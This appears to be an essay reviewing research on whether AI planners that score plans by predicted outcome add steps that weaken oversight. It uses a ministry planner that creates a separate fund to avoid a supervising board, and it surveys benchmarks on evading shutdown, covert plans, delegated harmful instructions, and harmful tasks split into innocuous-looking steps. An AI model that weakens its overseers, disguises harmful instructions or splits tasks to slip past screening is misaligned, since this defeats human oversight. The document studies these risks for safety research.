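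Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of the largest firms 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the kind of thinking at which AI excels. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests another explanation, that intelligence may trade off against other skills a chief executive needs, such as charisma. The differences among chief executives also count against Barak and Edelman's inference. Those at firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, lower than those at the largest firms, whose work involves more people and probably longer plans.

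AI Impacts partly accepts the argument but thinks it needs changing. On its view, unpredictability reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but not necessarily the skill needed to do well, because good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world are hard to find. The gap between a superintelligent AI and people with narrower AI tools may therefore be smaller than one would expect, but the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero. A commenter on the original essay added that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works. Barak and Edelman claim only that their conclusions are more likely to be true than false.

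They have a stronger point about training. A system that learns long tasks by trial and error gets little feedback, because one wrong step can end the attempt before it earns any reward. If a task has 50 steps and the system has a 95% chance of getting each one right, only about one attempt in 13 would succeed. This is a serious obstacle to training agents on long projects, but the ministry's planner avoids it by learning from the records of other people's programmes.

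### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use physics to argue for a similar limit. Small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a perfect reasoner eventually can't predict what the system will do. Detailed weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical averages for the same place.

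Errors grow even faster in pinball. According to a passage quoted in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the width of an atom would grow to more than two centimetres in 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's starting position five times as precisely would extend the forecast by only one bounce.

AI Impacts applies this to a kind of story about superintelligence. An AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because something inherently unpredictable would happen along the way.

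This is a convincing reply to that story, but a good planner would avoid such plans. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that people would ask an oracle for plans to solve problems, and that it could choose ones that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Professional pinball players similarly catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back, so it spends little time among the disks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that a careless argument from chaos would also prove that people can't make plans.

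Plan B depends only on an average, as a climate forecast does, so the planner doesn't have to predict which year this board would act or why.

Chaos matters more to how people carry out a plan. A pinball player succeeds by watching the ball and reacting, and AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods daily. This need to adjust gives a planner another reason to include re-invocations or a standing agent. A fixed ten-year plan for managing public opinion about the board would probably fail, whereas the fund would need little attention once it was running.

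### Whether fragility favours plans that gain power

If only robust plans survive execution, those plans might be the more dangerous ones. A planner that expects trouble has reason to prefer plans that hold spare resources, keep options open and remove anything that could interrupt them. Instrumental convergence predicts very similar steps.

Spare resources are most useful when nobody knows what will go wrong. Suppose 20 emergencies each have an independent 5% chance of happening, and each would ruin the programme unless the ministry could spend $1 million dealing with it. Preparing for each one separately would cost $20 million, but a shared reserve of $3 million would be enough 98% of the time. A fourth million would raise that figure by 1.3 percentage points, and a fifth by 0.2. If every million taken from the fields lowered the chance of success by half a point, the planner would stop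 at four. It would keep adding to the reserve only if doing so did not lower the programme's chance of success.

A simpler or more reversible plan can do as well as one with a reserve:

| Version of the programme | Chance that a step stays broken | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, no repairs | 5% | 7.7% |
| 50 steps, four failures in five repaired | 1% | 60% |
| 50 steps, with a reserve that raises repairs to nine in ten | 0.5% | 78% |
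| 25 steps, four failures in five repaired | 1% | 78% |
| 50 steps, each undone and tried once more if it fails | 0.25% | 88% |

The last row assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. This is reasonable for quarantines, which the ministry can try in one district, lift and redesign, but much less so for Plan C, because nobody can recall a microbe after releasing it. A planner has more reason to want a large reserve when a plan contains many steps that can't be undone.

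Removing interruptions also takes steps, which can fail too. In the 50-step programme where people repair four failures in five, the chance of success falls from 60.5% to 54.5% if the board halts one programme in ten. If a campaign to abolish the board added ten steps, and the programme would collapse if any of them stayed broken, the chance without the board would be 54.7%, so the campaign would gain almost nothing. If the separate fund added only two steps, the chance would be 59.3%. Fragility therefore discourages elaborate ways of gaining power but does little to discourage those that need only a few extra steps.

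The gain also depends on how well the rest of the plan works. In the version with no repairs, a board that halts one programme in ten lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, so even the fund might not be worth its cost.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to test the more general claim that rational agents tend to seek power. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which acts those desires would most often favour. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, allow more choices later or preserve the agent's desires, but no such bias towards survival or gathering resources.

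The biases can be small. In an illustration with three acts, the agent chooses the one that leaves least to chance with 38% probability and the one that leaves most with 29% probability. A bias toward leaving less to chance can also discourage an agent from becoming more powerful. Gallow notes that an agent that improves its own thinking may find it harder to foresee its later choices. Gathering resources also has drawbacks, and would delay an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

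These results are a good reason not to equate caution with seeking power, but they concern an agent whose aims are unknown. The ministry's planner has a known aim, which a board sometimes blocks, so the fund can be worthwhile even if most randomly chosen aims would give no reason to set it up.

### Novices following AI advice

Good advice can also fail because the people following it lack the skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them work alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a demanding virology workflow. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers,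 which might otherwise have blocked some answers.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced success or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

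Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that text can't. Novices gained more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that physical skill can limit what people achieve with AI's help.

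The laboratory trial is weak evidence about what stronger planners and skilled executors could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst-case risk, partly because models keep improving and people are getting better at using them. Their participants had to get advice from a chatbot piece by piece, and often couldn't tell when it was wrong. A ministry would receive a complete programme and hire agronomists and contractors who could correct many of its mistakes. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so a real project could be harder than the trial.

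The trial also doesn't show whether the people carrying out a harmful plan would notice that it was harmful, since the participants knew what each task was for. Many harmful steps also need no laboratory skill. The ministry, for example, would need only a lawyer and a bank account to set up the separate fund.

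## What planner–executor language-model agents show

Developers now build systems in which one language model writes a plan and another carries it out, with no person in between. These planner–executor systems are the closest existing equivalent of the ministry's planning service, so researchers could use them to measure how often a plan alone introduces harm.

Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, describe a system of this kind that works on websites. Suppose a user asks it to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

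1. The planner writes a short plan, which is to open the project's list of contributors and then identify and follow the top one.
2. The executor reads the web page and turns the current step into an action, such as clicking a particular link.
3. The planner receives the new page, along with the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan. It can now name the contributor, which it couldn't do before the executor opened the list.
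4. The executor takes its next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

At each step *t*,

plan(*t*) = Planner(request, earlier plans and actions, page at *t*)

action(*t*) = Executor(plan(*t*), page at *t*)

The third step is a re-invocation, like the ministry's monthly calls, but it happens after every action. Many other agents use a single model that reads the page, reasons briefly and chooses its next action. Such an agent never has to produce a complete plan that someone could review before it acts.

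An executor with no special training completed 9.85% of 165 web tasks without a planner. Adding a trained planner that wrote one fixed plan raised this to 29.6%, and revising the plan after every action raised it to 44.2%. Replanning added about 15 percentage points, roughly three times what monthly calls added in the ministry's example, so developers have a strong practical reason to call the planner often. With further training and written reasoning for both models, the system reached 57.6%.

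Commercial coding agents also separate planning from action. In plan mode, Anthropic's Claude Code reads the code, proposes a plan and waits for approval before it changes any files. It can also give parts of a job to sub-agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of problems that users reported with AI agents, includes a report from a Claude forum user who spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept adding unnecessary parts. Unexpected plans made up only 1.8% of the reports, while departures from the expected or agreed course made up 11.5%. But users report problems they notice, and they might not see a step like the separate fund as a problem.

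### Designing a clean test

A clean test would change only how the planner scores plans. Researchers could simulate the crop-disease programme, including a board that sometimes halts it, and have a planner write 100 candidate plans for each request. One rule would select the plan with the highest predicted chance of eradication, another would select the plan that reviewers rated highest, and a third would select a plan at random.

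Every selected plan would go to the same executor, with the same tools and instructions. Reviewers who didn't know which rule had selected a plan would compare it with a list of the board's powers and mark any step that weakened any of those powers. The researchers would then check the simulator's records to see whether the executor carried out the marked steps. They would also have each model do the whole task alone to see whether it weakened the board.

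Let *P* be the share of selected plans that contain a step that weakens the board. Let *a* be the chance that the executor weakens the board when the plan contains such a step, and *b* the chance that it does so when the plan doesn't. Then

share of runs that weaken the board = *Pa* + (1 − *P*)*b*

difference between two scoring rules = (difference in *P*) × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose 30% of outcome-scored plans and 5% of approval-scored plans contain such a step, with *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.04. Outcome scoring would then lead to a weakened board in about 27% of runs, and approval scoring in about 8%. If *a* and *b* were equal, the plan's contents would make no difference, and the danger would come from the executor.

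The researchers should repeat the test with a board that never halts anything. The fund would then only take staff away from the programme, so a planner that had chosen it to avoid a halt should stop choosing it. If outcome-scored plans still weakened the board just as often, the cause would be something else, such as a habit the planner had learned from its training text. The test would be affordable, since about 140 plans per rule would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%.

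### Planners that have learned from long tasks

The planner should also have been trained over a short horizon, which rules out many of the most capable models. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that last several hours, with the reward at the end. Such a model has a training horizon of several hours, even if it writes the ministry's plan in a minute.

Such a model might have learned to avoid interruptions to its work, and might write that habit into plans for others. Comparing scoring rules would still be fair, because every rule would choose from the same candidates. But many of the harmful candidates that the outcome rule could pick would come from this habit, so the result might exaggerate the danger from a planner that lacks the habit.

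Efforts to make planners and executors work together can add to the problem. *CoDA* (2025), which describes a planner–executor agent trained by reinforcement learning, warns that executors may not follow the plans when developers design the two parts separately. Training both parts together on the final result should help, but it would reward the planner for what the executor does later.

Plan-and-Act comes closer to the short-horizon case. Erdogan and colleagues had an agent attempt web tasks, used another model to select the successful attempts, and had GPT-4o write a plan to match each one. They then trained the planner to imitate those plans. This is a form of conditioning on success, and the planner received no reward for the results of its own plans.

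The planner's training horizon was still not perfectly short. The agent that made the attempts had been trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran their system on a separate set of tasks, looked at where it failed, and generated 5,000 more plans to address those weaknesses. So the results of its earlier plans influenced the planner's later training, although it was not rewarded for those results.

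Some developers publish versions of their models saved before reinforcement learning, and using one of these is a cleaner option. Training with MONA, which stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps, would be another way to get a suitable planner.

### Instrumental steps in written answers

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 such saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think for instrumental goals, using the 76 tasks of InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark. The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and appearing to share people's aims for strategic reasons. The model answers in writing, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. Scores of 0.5 or more count as instrumental.

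| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Highest point, early in reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5% after it learned from examples to 22.4% at the end of training, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model write more instrumental plans. The early peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end. The reinforcement stage rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. Such tasks give a model little reason to gather resources or avoid interruption, so we can infer little from this result about models that learn from long projects.

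The benchmark's questions also influence what the model writes. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and it must describe its planned actions, including any that people might not immediately notice. A covert plan in response shows that the model will write one when prompted. The ministry's planner was not prompted for covert actions and found the fund by comparing predicted results.

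Other benchmarks test agents that act. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave models seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do and varied eight conditions, including how closely people monitored the agent, how useful the instrumental behaviour was and whether the task could be finished honestly. This design resembles the experiment proposed earlier to find how large an advantage must be before a planner takes an unsafe step.

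Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the instrumental behaviour, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9%. The large differences between models fit Turner's argument about AI psychology. But each model both planned and acted, so these results mostly help to estimate *b*, the executor's tendency to misbehave when no plan includes the misbehaviour.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to changing the score. It has 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare, each in two versions. In one version, the agent receives an order to secure a particular result, such as a statistically significant finding. In the other, it learns only that something important depends on the result. Comparing the two can separate obedience to an order from an agent's own willingness to break rules to reach a target. But both versions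 put pressure on the agent to get a good result, so researchers would need a third in which its success depended on a reviewer approving its plan.

### Safety benchmarks for planners

A simpler executor makes it easier to see what the plan contributes. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested planners for a simulated household robot. The language model writes a sequence of high-level actions, and a fixed controller converts each one into movements. The controller does not check whether an action is safe, so any unsafe choice comes from the planner.

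The benchmark has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. When the request described a hazardous task in detail, the most cautious of nine agent designs refused only 10% of the time, and most of the others never refused. The agents often failed at these tasks anyway. Yin and colleagues compared the agents' success on hazardous tasks and on similar safe ones, and concluded that poor planning prevented more harm than caution did. Better planning could therefore make these agents more dangerous.

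These requests were harmful from the start, so the planner didn't have to introduce any danger. The 50 long tasks are closer to the ministry's problem. A robot might be told to cook a potato and then water a plant, and to turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on. The best design completed 70% of these tasks safely and 11% unsafely, and left the rest unfinished. Another completed 49% safely and 28% unsafely.

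The researchers then had GPT-4 inspect each step before the controller carried it out, and stop the task if the step was unsafe. This made almost no difference on the long tasks and blocked many safe ones. The check probably missed the danger because it comes from a missing step. Cooking a potato and watering a plant both look harmless, and only somebody who considers the whole plan will notice that the burner is still on. Leaving the burner on doesn't help the robot water the plant, so these failures are evidence of carelessness rather than instrumental planning.

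Yin and colleagues found that changing the language model made little difference to how safely the agents handled detailed hazardous tasks. Later results cast some doubt on this. An agent design called LLM-Planner refused none of those tasks with GPT-4, but *SafeMind* (2025) reports that it refused 37% with GPT-4o. The two studies may have set up the agent differently, so the newer model may not explain the whole increase.

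*SafetyALFRED* (2026) found that models often recognised a hazard in a picture but neglected it when planning a task. Adding a separate safety judge that described the hazard to the planner helped considerably in some cases, raising one model's success at dealing with misused appliances from 0.7% to 71.1%. This supports Drexler's view that separate roles can get better results from imperfect systems. It also suggests that telling a planner what is wrong may work better than stopping it, though many hazards remained even when the judge had identified them correctly.

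*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of this field, describes a newer suite of 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately, which would help researchers find where a failure began. But these benchmarks mainly cover fires, breakages and injuries. A planner could do well on all of them and still fail to recognize that a payment arrangement can keep an auditor from noticing problems.

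### From the planner to the executor

How much harm a plan does also depends on how faithfully the executor follows it. *OptAgent* (2026) tested agents that help run buildings and found that executors followed the plan in 82.7% of 2,650 cases, rising to 86.6% when the executor was a smaller model than the planner. If executors ignored harmful steps no more often than useful ones, they would carry out about four in five of the harmful steps.

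An executor can also depart from a plan by accident. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studied this in two kinds of puzzle and found that in failed attempts, the planner and executor often disagreed about the puzzle's current state. The study measures how accurate each model is about that state separately from whether the executor pursues the goal it receives. A clean test would need both measures, because an executor that skipped the fund might have objected to it or misread the page.

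*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous requests. Each model first handled the requests alone, then acted as a planner that could pass instructions to a second copy of itself, which saw only those instructions. In a further version, the second copy could use simulated tools.

| Model | Fully complied alone | Executor fully carried out instructions | Executor made a malicious tool call |
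|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% | 16.3% |

The first two columns are not quite comparable. If a planner removes the harm from a request and the executor carries out all of what remains, the second column still counts this as full execution. Malicious tool calls are a better measure. For GPT-5, the executor made such calls in 17 tasks, but the planner had passed on openly harmful instructions in only five. In at least 12 tasks, therefore, the calls followed instructions that a judge model had classed as cleaned up. Either the judge misclassified some instructions or the executor inferred a harmful purpose from instructions that looked harmless.

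In the further experiment that comes closest to the clean test, Ying and colleagues removed pressure to finish the task, such as a deadline, from the planner's instructions and left the executor unchanged. DeepSeek's planner then passed on harmful instructions in 14 tasks instead of 32, while GPT-5's did so in 3 instead of 1. So a planner's incentives can affect what reaches the executor, at least for one model. But the experiment changed a sentence in the prompt rather than the rule for choosing among plans, and people had supplied the harmful aim.

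When the planner was warned that somebody would trace every action back to it, full execution fell from 38 of 49 tasks to 11 for DeepSeek but rose from 18 to 26 for GPT-5. Ying and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 responded by writing instructions that looked cleaner and were easier for the executor to accept. That would worry the ministry if true, but with so few tasks the rise could be partly chance, and some of the extra instructions may have been harmless.

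Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate the effect of the planner from that of wording. They rewrote harmful requests as routine office work and gave them to an executor directly, through a planner, or through a planner with a message saying the plan was already approved. Across 114 requests, the rewording alone raised compliance by about 16 percentage points for the GPT and Gemini models and 24 for DeepSeek, but had almost no effect on Claude.

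The planner mostly helped by refusing. In one set of 30 runs with the original wording, the GPT executor complied in 1 of 16 runs (6.3%) after the planner refused and in 11 of 14 (78.6%) after it wrote steps. Liu and colleagues point out that 78.6% is higher than the 64.4% compliance with reworded requests that had no planner. Turning a request into steps may make it more dangerous, but the planner probably refused the most obviously harmful requests, and the executor might have accepted the rest anyway. The sample is also tiny.

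Their most useful result for the ministry is that executors complied more often when told that the planner had validated the task. The GPT and DeepSeek executors each complied with 60% of the reworded requests under that instruction, but with 13.3% and 23.3% respectively when told to evaluate the task independently. An executor that could question a step would add a check on Plan B with little extra effort, although it would still have to recognise what the fund was for. The tests used no real tools and relied on a language model to judge compliance, so they measure willingness to comply, not the damage that would result.

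An executor may also see too little of the plan to object. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks, each split into three to nine steps that are meant to look harmless separately. The researchers checked this by showing safety-screening models each step on its own. The lawyer, the bank and the clerk who set up the separate fund likewise see only their own parts of the plan. In the benchmark, however, someone starts with a harmful task and splits it up. An outcome-scored planner might produce a similar arrangement simply because different executors do different jobs.

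Checking the finished work may not help much. *AgentS4D* (2026) examined 4,461 unsafe runs by agents that work with files and other office tools. In 818 of them, the delivered result showed no evidence of the problem, and 810 of those runs still completed the task. About 27% of all the unsafe runs had both faults in assessment or planning and unsafe actions or effects. This doesn't show that the plans caused the actions, because one misunderstanding by the same agent could explain both.

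### Current ability and incidents

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

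Sixteen hours is two working days, but the ministry's programme lasts ten years. A system that succeeded at half of its two-day tasks would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time if its failures were independent and nobody repaired them. In practice, more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). For now, people often have a chance to notice what a long-running agent is doing, but they may notice less as agents need less help.

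METR's August 2026 investigation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation took part. The agents coordinated and adapted during the run, so the incident is better evidence about long-running agents than about harm from a written plan chosen for its predicted results.

### What each side can take from these studies

None of these studies isolates the danger that comes from the plan itself. Each one either leaves the method of choosing plans unchanged, has one model both plan and act, or starts with a request that is already harmful.

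People who think the danger is in the plan can point out that executors often follow plans, including those whose steps hide a harmful purpose. The results with DeepSeek also suggest that pressure to succeed can make a planner pass on more harm. But people who hold this view still need to show that a planner given an innocent request adds steps that weaken oversight because those steps improve its predicted result.

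Some results also support using separate roles and checks. A planner that refuses, an executor that questions its instructions and a judge that points out hazards can each prevent a great deal of harm. Claude's results show that passing work between models need not make it more dangerous. But these checks were mostly tested on harm that a language model could recognise, and nobody has shown that they would catch something as subtle as a small change to how a ministry pays its contractors.

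If researchers ran the clean test with current models and found no difference between the scoring rules, the planner's forecasts might have been too poor to show the advantage of weakening the board. Researchers could check this by giving the planner the simulator's true probabilities. If it still left the board alone when it was told that the fund would raise the chance of success from 72% to 78%, that would be much better evidence against plan-carried danger.
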